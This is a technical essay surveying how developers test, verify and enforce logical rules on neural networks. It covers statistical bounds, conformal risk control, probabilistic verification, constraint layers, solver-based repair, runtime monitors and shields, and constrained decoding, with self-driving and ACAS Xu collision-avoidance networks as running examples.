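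Poor records can also undermine the calculation. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", a reader can't tell whether all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A developer who tests many rules should therefore record which rule each output broke.

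### Choosing the threshold from data

So far, we have assumed that the network and its threshold are fixed before the test. Conformal risk control instead uses the data to choose a setting that keeps the violation rate below a target r. For the red/green rule, this setting can be the threshold, because raising it makes the system report fewer labels, which can remove violations but never add them.

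The developer collects n fresh frames, called the calibration set, and picks the lowest threshold at which

(number of violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r.

The added 1 allows for the next frame being a violation. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains the theorem behind this procedure. If the calibration frames and the next frame are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then the next frame breaks the rule with probability at most r.

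Even if no calibration frame breaks the rule, 1/(n + 1) has to be at most r, so the method needs roughly 1/r frames. For r = 1 in 10,000, it needs 9,999. A frame breaks the rule when the lower of its two scores exceeds the threshold. With 9,999 frames, the developer has to set the threshold at the largest of these lower scores, so that no calibration frame breaks the rule. The next frame then breaks the rule only if its lower score exceeds all of theirs. Each of the 10,000 frames is equally likely to have the largest lower score, so the probability is 1 in 10,000, or less if there are ties.

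This is a third of the 30,000 frames that the 3/n bound needs, but the guarantee is weaker because its probability is averaged over both the next frame and all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. In practice, the developer collects one set and keeps its threshold for months. With 9,999 frames and no ties, there is a 37% chance that this threshold's true violation rate is above 1 in 10,000, and a 5% chance that it is above 3 in 10,000, which matches the 3/n bound.

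The guarantee is also an average over inputs. Suppose 1% of frames show fog, and the network breaks the rule on 1% of those and never in clear weather. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, but a driver in fog faces a rate of 1 in 100. The theorem doesn't give a probability for any particular frame, and it would still hold if all the violations occurred at one badly lit junction.

The theorem also requires that raising the threshold never causes a violation, but raising it can break rules that require some label to be present, such as the two in the driving dataset. According to *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum when this condition fails. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This doesn't help with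 the driving rules, because at the highest threshold the system reports nothing and breaks the rule that every box must contain an agent. The repaired loss is therefore at its maximum at every threshold, and no threshold qualifies.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves more generally that risk control follows from stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example hardly changes how well the chosen setting performs. This lets developers use settings other than a single threshold, but they have to show that their procedure is stable.

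### Sampling where violations are likely

The fog example also shows how to estimate the rate with fewer tests. In 10,000 ordinary frames, a tester would expect one violation, which gives an estimate with a typical error of 100%. Suppose the tester instead takes half of the frames from foggy weather. These 5,000 frames should contain about 50 violations. Fog is 50 times as common in the test as on the road, so each violation counts as 1/50. The weighted total is 1, so the estimated rate is still 1 in 10,000, but its typical error falls to about 14%.

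Statisticians call this importance sampling. The related cross-entropy method starts with a rough guess about where failures occur and shifts the sampling towards those conditions as failures appear. Salako and Muhammad list both among the methods that speed up exposure to rare, dangerous driving scenarios. Researchers have used both to test complete self-driving systems.

The weights are correct only if the tester knows how common each condition is in use. If 3% of frames on the road are foggy instead of 1%, the true rate is three times the estimate. The tester also has to know which conditions make the network fail. If it fails when a red lorry stops behind a green light, and the test contains no such scene, the estimate will be too low and the tester won't be able to tell from the results. Testers usually generate the rare conditions in a simulator, so they also have to show that the network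 fails about as often there as on the road.

### Computing the rate from the weights

Probabilistic verification computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the violation rate instead of estimating it from samples. It needs a formula for the distribution of inputs.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) adapts branch and bound to this task. The algorithm sorts boxes of inputs into those where every input provably obeys the rule, those where every input provably breaks it, and undecided ones, which it splits again. The violation rate is at least the probability of the boxes that break the rule, and at most that probability plus the probability of the undecided boxes.

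Suppose a network has one input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and breaks its rule exactly when x is above 0.7, so the true violation rate is 30%. If the verifier's bounds are tight enough, it can prove after the first cut that the lower half obeys the rule, so the rate is at most 50%. After cutting the upper half, it can prove that every x above 0.75 breaks the rule, which puts the rate between 25% and 50%. Two more cuts narrow this to between 25% and 31.25%.

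Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits converge to the true rate under mild conditions. On a robustness problem for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, their algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Their algorithm can also check statements that combine several probabilities, such as the claim that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as others.

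Newer methods differ mostly in what they split. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, sample points near the border between safe and unsafe inputs and use them to build a decision tree that divides the input space. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the state of units inside the network.

Faster algorithms don't remove the difficulty. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting the inputs on which a network breaks a rule is #P-complete, making it one of the hardest problems of counting solutions. Their proof builds on Katz and colleagues' method for encoding logical puzzles as networks. Each solution of a puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast method for counting violations would also count solutions quickly. In their experiments, an exact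 count took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and did not finish in 24 hours for networks with five.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate method. It repeatedly cuts the input region in two and keeps one part at random. When the part is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales the result up. The estimate from a single run can be far too high, but they use Markov's inequality to show that the lowest estimate from 350 runs is a valid lower limit with more than 99% confidence. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper limit. For one aircraft network, this put the share of violating inputs between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours.

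At rates this high, plain sampling would do better. With 30,000 random points, a tester could estimate a share of 3.5% to within about 0.3 percentage points at the same confidence, and running such a small network 30,000 times takes little computation. The exact methods are more useful when the rate is too small to estimate by sampling or when the limits must hold with certainty.

### A share of volume and a rate in use

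Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of possible inputs that break the rule, and they suggest that it estimates the probability of an unsafe action. This is right only if all inputs are equally likely. In the example with one input, the violations lie above 0.7 and fill 30% of the range. If 99.9% of the inputs in use are below 0.5, the network breaks the rule at most 0.1% of the time. If most inputs in use are above 0.7, it could break the rule much more than 30% of the time. For camera images, static fills nearly all of the volume, so the violation rate is a very poor estimate of how often the rule is broken in use.

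Boetius and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each box by its probability in use, but someone has to supply those probabilities. This may be possible for a controller with a few sensor readings, but not for street scenes. To certify very low violation rates, the probability formula must also be accurate for very rare events. If it gives inputs above 0.7 a probability of one in a billion when the true figure is one in a million, the computed violation rate is a thousand times too low, even though every step of the proof is correct. The developer would need about three million independent observations from actual use to detect the error with 95% confidence.

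### When the inputs change

All of these methods assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, or from the one in the formula. If fog becomes ten times as common in winter, the violation rate in our example rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. More generally, if no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common as in the test, the violation rate can't rise more than tenfold. A developer who can defend such a limit can test against a target ten times as strict to compensate. But no such limit exists for conditions that never occurred in the test, and performance can collapse there, as SATNet's did on harder Sudoku puzzles.

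Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference to a car that moves from one city to another. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. The car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city, just enough to support the claim there. If φ is 100%, the car needs no more driving. At 99%, it needs about 19 million more miles in the new city, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

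More driving in the old city can even make the result worse. The cautious assessor must consider that the car may be almost perfect in the old city and just miss the target in the new one. A very long clean record in the old city fits this possibility better than the alternatives, so the assessor gives it more weight. At φ = 80%, the number of miles needed in the new city eventually grows without limit as the old city's record gets longer.

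A more recent example uses much weaker targets. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume that 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, and take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per scenario. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds very little. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer scenarios.

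That saving is useful when tests are expensive, but the method covers the easier case, in which the new conditions are no worse than the old. A car that has driven only in summer can't rely on that assumption in its first winter. The 90% confidence is also a judgement. Fewer difficult scenarios make it plausible, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave deriving it from the two distributions to future work. A season with less rain could still have more glare from a low sun, which a particular network might handle badly.

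### When the network changes

After a network is retrained, neither earlier counts of rule violations nor earlier proofs carry over directly. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, where an attempted repair can introduce a new fault. The possible harm has no upper limit, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

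Developers can at least rerun a retrained network on stored frames, which is much cheaper than driving again. This gives a valid bound on how often the network breaks the rule over the distribution of those frames, as long as nobody used them for training or for choosing between versions. If the developers use violations found in those frames to fix the network, they need fresh frames to get a valid bound for the fixed version.

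Zhao and colleagues treat a new software version like a new city, so the same figures apply. But it is hard to justify high confidence that the new version is no worse when all of the network's weights have changed. The 2026 work on seasonal driving assumes a fixed system and leaves software updates to later research.

Developers can also limit the damage while they gather evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release self-driving cars in stages. The first stage involves little driving, so even a fairly high failure rate would probably cause few accidents. If it goes well, the clean record supports a prediction about a somewhat longer period, and the developer expands the fleet accordingly. This approach never establishes a failure rate of one in a billion before release, and the developer would have to return to a small fleet after a major retraining.

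## The case for guaranteeing each output instead of the network

If a system corrects or replaces every output that breaks the red/green rule, the car never receives a report of both colours, however often the network produces one. Supporters of this approach want to avoid searching for a proof about the whole network or running the billions of hours of testing. In *SMILE*, a doctoral thesis on enforcing rules in networks, Francobaldi (2026) notes that making a network obey a rule is even harder than verifying that it does. By contrast, checking one output against the red/green rule takes two comparisons.

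The approach takes two forms. Eleonora Giunchiglia, Antonio Vergari, Guy Van den Broeck and others build the rule into the last layer, which then produces only permitted outputs. Kong and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a separate component that checks each output. Engineers call this runtime assurance when they use it to supervise a component they do not trust.

### Removing the forbidden cases

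*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed et al., 2022) presents a layer of the first kind. The layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination of labels to zero and rescales the rest. The table shows this for two pairs of scores, with the labels treated as independent.

| Case | Scores 0.51 and 0.51: before | after | Scores 0.9 and 0.6: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
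| Red and green | 0.26 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Green only | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

For the first pair, the layer removes the 0.26 probability of "red and green" and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.74. If the system then reports the most probable case, its output obeys the rule. It reports red for the second pair, but red and green are tied for the first, and the rule doesn't determine which to report.

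The guarantee holds only if the system reports a whole combination of labels rather than deciding each label separately. Suppose a rule requires exactly one of "car", "bus" and "cyclist", and each has a probability of one third after rescaling. A system that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each label reports none of them and breaks the rule, even though the layer gave the combination with no labels a probability of zero.

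The layer is active during training, so the loss depends only on the rescaled probabilities. If the light is red, raw scores of 0.99 for red and 0.9 for green give "red only" a rescaled probability of 0.91. Raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which obey the rule even without the layer, give 0.89. The loss is therefore slightly lower for the pair that breaks the rule. If a developer later removes the layer to save time, or uses the raw scores elsewhere in the car, those scores may often break the rule.

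### Why the circuits can become huge

To rescale, the layer must compute the total probability of all permitted combinations. Giunchiglia and colleagues counted 4,985,868 of them under the 243 rules of ROAD-R. Adding up nearly five million terms for every box in every frame would take far too long, so developers compile the rules once, before training, into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results across combinations.

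Suppose two cameras watch the same 20 traffic lights, and a rule requires them to agree on whether each light is red. About a million combinations of the 40 labels obey this rule. A circuit that handles the lights one at a time needs only a short formula for each. If the cameras give a light the scores r and s, they agree on it with probability rs + (1 − r)(1 − s), and the probability that they agree on all 20 lights is the product of 20 such numbers. But a circuit that processes all of one camera's labels first must keep track of about a million separate cases before it can compare any of them with the other camera's labels, and each additional light doubles that number.

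A good order solves the problem here, but some rules link so many labels that no order helps. There is also a general reason to expect some rules to be hard to compile. If every score is 0.5, each combination of n labels has probability 1/2^n, so multiplying the total probability of the permitted combinations by 2^n gives the number of them. A compiler that quickly produced a small circuit for every rule could therefore quickly count the solutions of any logical puzzle, which is the #P-complete problem from the previous section. This argument concerns the worst case, and most of the driving rules involve only two labels, which can make them much easier to compile.

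### Adjusting the scores directly

Other layers avoid the sum by changing the scores. A simple layer of this kind could keep red's score, r, and lower green's to at most 1 − r. Scores of 0.51 and 0.51 would become 0.51 and 0.49. Red and green can never both exceed 0.5, because 1 − r is below 0.5 whenever r is above it. The order matters because, with scores of 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, a layer that kept green's score and lowered red's would cut red to 0.4, and the system would report green, the less likely colour.

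An early rule layer called CCN could only handle rules with at least one positive label, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". In ROAD-R, 214 of the 243 rules forbid a pair of labels, so CCN could not enforce them. CCN's successor handles any rule written with "and", "or" and "not" over the output labels. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues report in *CCN+* that it outperformed both ordinary networks and the best earlier methods on 19 datasets, one of them from autonomous driving. *PiShield*, by Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, provides ready-made layers of this type, which developers can add during training or only afterwards.

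It is less clear that such layers are the best way to get compliance. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks with rules of varying difficulty. They found that a solver that computes the nearest permitted output did better than differentiable correction layers, which rely on heuristics. On tasks with yes/no labels, the most accurate model almost never broke the rules, even though it had not been given them.

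That model was sequential, which may explain its success. A network with separate, independent scores cannot represent "red or green with equal probability, but never both". The best it can do is give each colour a probability of 0.5, which puts a probability of 0.25 on both together. A model that decides on red first, and then on green given that decision, can represent the rule exactly. A developer who needs a guarantee, rather than "almost never" on artificial tasks, could still put the solver behind the sequential model.

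### Rules about positions and commands

Many rules constrain continuous quantities, such as a pedestrian's position. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, by Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, introduces a probabilistic algebraic layer for these rules. It covers any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", which can describe a map with several polygonal obstacles. As before, the layer sets the probability of the forbidden region to zero and rescales the rest, but it computes the rescaling factor with an integral over the permitted region instead of a sum over permitted cases.

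The method describes the probabilities with polynomials because they can be integrated exactly over a region made up of triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. A program cuts the region into these pieces and works out the integral once, as a formula in the polynomial's coefficients. For each new input, the network supplies new coefficients and the layer inserts them into the formula. The one-time preparation took 17 seconds on one intricate map.

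The team tested the layer on paths of pedestrians, cyclists and cars that a drone had filmed on the Stanford campus, with buildings and other obstacles marked as forbidden. The networks had to predict a position from five earlier points on the path. Those with a standard output (a mixture of bell curves) put 14% to 21% of the probability on forbidden ground on average, and up to 70% for some paths. The new layer put none there and also gave the actual positions a higher probability. However, each position has only two coordinates. The integral is #P-hard in general and takes much more computation as the number of predicted quantities grows.

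A prediction can still be forbidden even if the layer gives forbidden positions zero probability. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 across a path, except between 0.4 and 0.6, where there is a tree. The average position is 0.5, in the middle of the tree. A system that needs a single position can instead draw one at random from the distribution or take the most probable one. Kurscheidt and colleagues say that finding the most probable one efficiently is still an open problem for their layer.

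CAffNet, the layer for affine rules, produces a single point. Suppose the network proposes two commands, 1.4 and 1.2, and the rules limit each command to at most 1 and their sum to at most 1.5. For each rule and each pair of rules, CAffNet moves the proposal to a point exactly at the limits of those rules, which gives six candidates. It discards those that break another rule, leaving (0.85, 0.65), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and outputs the one nearest to the proposal, (0.85, 0.65). A second network can also learn to move the candidates along the boundary if that works better for the task.

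Zhao and colleagues tested CAffNet on 1,000 optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. The aim was to minimise a number called the objective. IPOPT is a conventional solver, and HardNet is an earlier layer not built for more rules than outputs.

| Method | Average objective | Equations broken | Time for all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −0.349 | 0% | 25.7 s |
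| Network with penalty | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
| HardNet | −0.318 | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 1.3 s |
| CAffNet, fewer candidates | −0.343 | 0% | 0.7 s |
| CAffNet with a transformer | −0.158 | 0% | 1.3 s |

CAffNet satisfied every rule, and its solutions were close to the conventional solver's and took about a twentieth of the time. The same layer also satisfied every rule when placed after a transformer (a different network architecture), but the solutions were worse than those of the network with a penalty. The amount of computation would also rise steeply on larger problems. Writing each equation as two inequalities gives 11 rules here and up to 1,023 candidates. With 40 rules and ten outputs, there would be about 1.2 billion candidates.

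### Repairing a prediction with a solver

Developers who cannot or do not want to change a network can repair its outputs afterwards, as Giunchiglia and colleagues did for the driving videos. Each repair is a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which some statements must hold (here the 243 rules) and each of the others (here the 41 reported labels) carries a penalty if it is made false. Finding the repair with the lowest total penalty is NP-complete in general, but on this dataset the solver needed at most about a millisecond per box. With 20 boxes per frame and 30 frames a second, that is at most about 0.6 seconds of computing per second of video.

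Repair's effect on accuracy depended on how changes were weighted. When every change had the same weight, detection scores fell for all six networks, by 0.16 to 0.40 points on the looser of two standards for how well a box must fit. When the weights reflected how reliably the network detects each label, scores never fell and rose by up to 0.18 points. These figures use the best of nine thresholds for each network. The most accurate system combined repair with a Łukasiewicz penalty in training and scored 31.81. The penalty alone scored 31.78, so repair added the guarantee but barely changed accuracy.

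Weighting every change equally probably does harm because it favours whichever repair needs the fewest changes. An empty box must be given an agent, and every agent except a traffic light must also have a location. Adding "traffic light" takes one change and adding "car" takes two, so a solver that only counts changes favours turning empty boxes into traffic lights. Better weights reduce this problem but can't remove it, because the solver can only add labels to a box, even when the network drew the box around a shadow and the right repair is to delete it.

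Repair also works for some rules that depend on the input. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) studied networks that predict how a car, a drone or a patient's blood glucose will change. A car at rest with no throttle should stay at rest, but ordinary networks predicted that it would drift. The team divided the inputs into small regions and used a trusted scientific model to estimate the range of outputs in each. If that range is 0 to 0.2 and the network predicts 0.5, the system uses 0.2. They prove that this increases the prediction error by a limited amount, which shrinks as the regions get smaller. They guarantee that the output stays close to the trusted model, so the output's reliability depends on that model's accuracy.

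### Monitors, fallbacks and shields

A runtime monitor can also reject an output and switch to a simpler controller. In the earlier example of the car in a crosswind, c + 2s₂ − s₁ must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. If the last two readings are s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1.5, the change in velocity c must lie between −3.25 and −0.75. If the network outputs −0.5, the monitor rejects it and uses the fallback c = s₁ − 2s₂ = −2, which makes the expression exactly zero. With this monitor, the proof that the car stays on the road holds for any network, even an unverified one.

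This works only if the car can carry out the fallback. If it can change its velocity by at most 1 unit per step, it cannot execute −2, although −1 would still be enough. After readings of 0 and 3, c would have to be below −4.75, and no available command is that low. A monitor therefore has to intervene while the car can still continue safely.

Designers of shields for learned controllers work out in advance which situations make failure unavoidable. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can change its speed by at most one cell per step before each move. At the wall with a speed of 2, it can only slow to 1, so it crashes. Two cells from the wall with a speed of 3, it will also crash, because it has to move at least two cells and reaches the wall with a speed of at least 2. Three cells away with a speed of 3, it can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop just in time. The designer works backwards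 from the lost situations in this way until no new ones turn up, and the shield then blocks every action that could lead to one. With three cells left and a speed of 3, the shield allows only braking. The method needs a model of how the world responds to each action, and the number of situations multiplies with every quantity in the model.

For continuous motion, engineers often use control barrier functions, which tighten the limits as danger gets closer. Zhao and colleagues tested them with CAffNet on a simulated wheeled robot among three obstacles. Roughly, the robot's speed toward an obstacle, in metres per second, could not exceed its distance from the obstacle in metres. At any given position this is an affine limit on the robot's commands, so CAffNet can enforce it. The CAffNet robot got close to its goal without a collision, while the robots controlled by HardNet and by a network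 with a penalty hit obstacles. However, it did worse on a combined measure of distance from the goal and control effort, scoring about twice as high as the other two (lower is better). When the researchers added the same correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. Developers with access to the network therefore have a good reason to train with the correction active.

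### The argument for checking every output

Kong and colleagues generalize this practice. They argue that every output should pass a symbolic check when developers can state the rules, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. They exclude continuous rules such as linear limits, for which they consider built-in layers sufficient. They focus on rules that link many discrete choices, as in puzzles, schedules and delivery routes.

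In this design, a network proposes a solution, a checker lists specific errors, such as two cells in the third row that both contain a 5, and the network uses the list to try again. After a fixed number of attempts, a conventional solver takes over. Every output has therefore either passed the check or come from the solver, and the proof of zero violations relies only on this. In one cited example, a neural solver for delivery routes with 100 stops and fixed time windows produced invalid routes in 38.22% of cases. Another method with up to ten rounds of correction reduced this to 0.03%, so a conventional solver is still needed for the remaining cases.

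The proof is sound, but Sudoku is an odd choice for showing the design's value. Checking a grid takes less than a microsecond, and running the network takes about 10 milliseconds. A modern solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, so a typed puzzle is better solved without the network. The design makes more sense when solving is slow, or when the input is a photograph and the network has to read the digits. With a photograph, the solver guarantees a grid that fits the digits the network read, but the network may have misread them.

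Kong and colleagues also say that a purely neural system would prove them wrong if it broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a preregistered benchmark with inputs unlike those in training. The system could not use a solver or checker, or have an architecture that enforced the rules. This test is useful, but it doesn't fit the claim very well, because a network that broke the red/green rule on 0.5% of frames would pass. At 30 frames a second, that network would break the rule about every seven seconds. The sequential model of Buleshnyi and colleagues suggests that low violation rates are achievable for some rules. Such rates would weaken the empirical part of the argument, but not the case for checking individual outputs.

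The better argument for guaranteeing each output is that proving a network obeys a rule takes a lot of computation and is out of reach for most large networks, while checking an output often takes almost no time. The theoretical argument goes too far. It relies on a theorem that neural approximations of computable functions always fail on some inputs. If this applied to every rule, nobody could ever prove that a network obeys one, yet verifiers have done so for the small aircraft networks over whole ranges of inputs.

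### Language models

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero before the model picks one. Suppose a model fills in a form where the fields "red" and "green" can't both be "yes". Once it has written "yes" for red, the program allows only "no" for green, so the completed form always obeys the rule.

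Constrained decoding resembles the semantic layer but gives different probabilities, because it rescales at each step rather than over whole outputs. If the model gives each colour 0.51, constrained decoding with the red field first produces "red only" 51% of the time, "green only" 25% and "neither" 24%. The semantic layer would give 34%, 34% and 32%. The order of the fields therefore affects how often the system reports each colour, and reversing it would favour green.

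The program also has to determine whether a partial text can still become a valid one. This is easy for a form or a date, but for a partly filled Sudoku grid it amounts to solving the puzzle. For rules of this kind, it is simpler to let the model finish and then check the result. A 2026 paper by Kong and colleagues collected evidence for such checks from models dating from 2023 to 2025. One model proved about 53% of a set of competition problems in a single pass, while a different system that submitted every step of its search to the proof checker Lean reached 95.08%. Part of the difference may come from the models, but every proof that Lean accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement.

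Kong and colleagues' programming example is much weaker. GPT-4 solved 80% of a set of programming tasks on the first attempt, and 91% when it could revise its code after running tests it had written. They list both 95.08% and 91% as certified rates. But 9% of the programs still failed, so the tests evidently let wrong programs through. The tests covered only inputs chosen by GPT-4, the same model whose code they were checking.

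Giving a language model access to a solver doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Models sometimes answer without calling the solver, ignore its result, or translate the problem incorrectly. Kong and colleagues propose that software outside the model run the check every time, which deals with the first two failures but not with incorrect translation. If a hospital asks for a schedule in which no nurse works two nights in a row, and the model writes "no more than two nights in a row", the solver will approve schedules that the hospital ruled out.

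### What a passed check leaves open

A fallback is useful only if the system rarely needs it. More than 90% of the predictions on the driving videos broke a rule, and a car that braked each time would hardly move. Soft enforcement still helps here, because fewer violations mean fewer interventions. The fallback also has to be safe. A car that treats a traffic light as red whenever the predictions about it contradict each other could stop at a green light on a fast road and be hit from behind. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but its collision-avoidance system can return to older lookup tables, as in one proposed safety net for ACAS Xu. Kong and colleagues suggest a "safe template" for cases where checking takes too long, but some systems have no known safe template.

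Rules can also conflict, but CAffNet's guarantee assumes that every input has at least one permitted output. A car might have to stay in its lane, keep clear of a pedestrian and brake no harder than its tyres allow. At some speeds no command satisfies all three rules, so someone has to decide in advance which one to relax.

Critics point out that the checker also needs a certificate. For many rules this is manageable. Engineers don't have to trust the MaxSAT solver, because a few lines of code can check the repaired labels against all 243 rules. If a bug makes the solver return a repair that satisfies the rules but is not the best one, the labels will be less accurate but still comply. Built-in layers contain more code, and rounding can push a result just past a limit, so a separate final check is worthwhile for them too. Engineers still have to show that this check runs on every output,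 in time, and on working hardware.

A corrected output can also hide a problem. Suppose a faulty camera leads the network to score both colours 0.99. The network then puts 98% of the probability on an impossible case, a clear sign that something is wrong. The semantic layer removes that 98% and outputs just under 50% each for red and green, as it might for an ordinary blurred image. A developer can preserve the warning by recording how much probability the layer removed and triggering the fallback when the amount is large.

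Even a system with working sensors can satisfy a rule while misreading its inputs. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) considers systems in which a network reads two digits and a fixed program adds them. If the digits are 3 and 5 but the network reads 2 and 6, the program still outputs the correct total, 8. When a network learns this kind of solution in training, researchers call it a reasoning shortcut.

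Rules are hardest to enforce when they depend on facts that the monitor can't observe. For example, a car must brake for a pedestrian, but if the network misses the pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the network's labels won't flag "accelerate" as a violation. Radar would give the monitor independent evidence, but it also misses people, so the developer would again have to make a claim about an error rate and do all the testing that requires.

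Kong and colleagues reply that partial certification is better than none. In drug discovery, for instance, a system can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding and leave toxicity to a network. That is fair as long as its users know which part has the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues warn that relying too much on their method could lead to unsafe behaviour if the stated rules omit a relevant hazard.

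## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as a test case

The proofs for the ACAS Xu networks are about individual advisories, but the system has to keep two aircraft apart for a whole encounter. Researchers have tried proofs, exhaustive checks and fallbacks on these networks, so they are a good test of how far proofs about individual outputs carry over to the whole system.

### From lookup tables to 45 networks

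ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Engineers worked out the expected cost of each advisory in advance and stored the costs in lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, each covering nearly 90 million situations. They take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical avionics computers.

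Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. The version that most researchers study has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together they need less than 3 megabytes. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
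- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured anticlockwise from the aircraft's nose in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, also in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second.

The network outputs a score for each advisory, and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of situations where it advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it advises a turn. A single average over all situations would hide this difference, because most situations need no turn. Some of the mismatches on turns may be mild, such as a weak left in place of a strong left.

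### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten rules. Rule 3 forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With s for an advisory's score, it requires that

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then s(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

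Rule 5 demands a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left:

if 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400,
then s(strong right) is the lowest score.

The table gives the results that Katz and colleagues reported in 2017. The times cover only the cases that Reluplex settled.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
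| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
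| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9. Near intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex tested 171 combinations of a rule and a network in about ten days of computing. It proved that the rule held in 130, showed that it failed in 36, and left five undecided. Katz and colleagues add that their software used ordinary rounded arithmetic, with safeguards that kept the errors small but did not strictly guarantee the results.

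Rule 2, one of the two refuted rules, turned out to be too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues report is acceptable. The counterexample to the other, rule 8, showed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

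Later verifiers are much faster than Reluplex. On these networks, one that computes the exact set of outputs a network can produce was on average about 19 times as fast, and an approximate version, which can fail to reach a verdict, was about 118 times as fast. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding every input to a grid before it reaches the network, so that a checker only has to run the network on each grid point, without analysing its weights.

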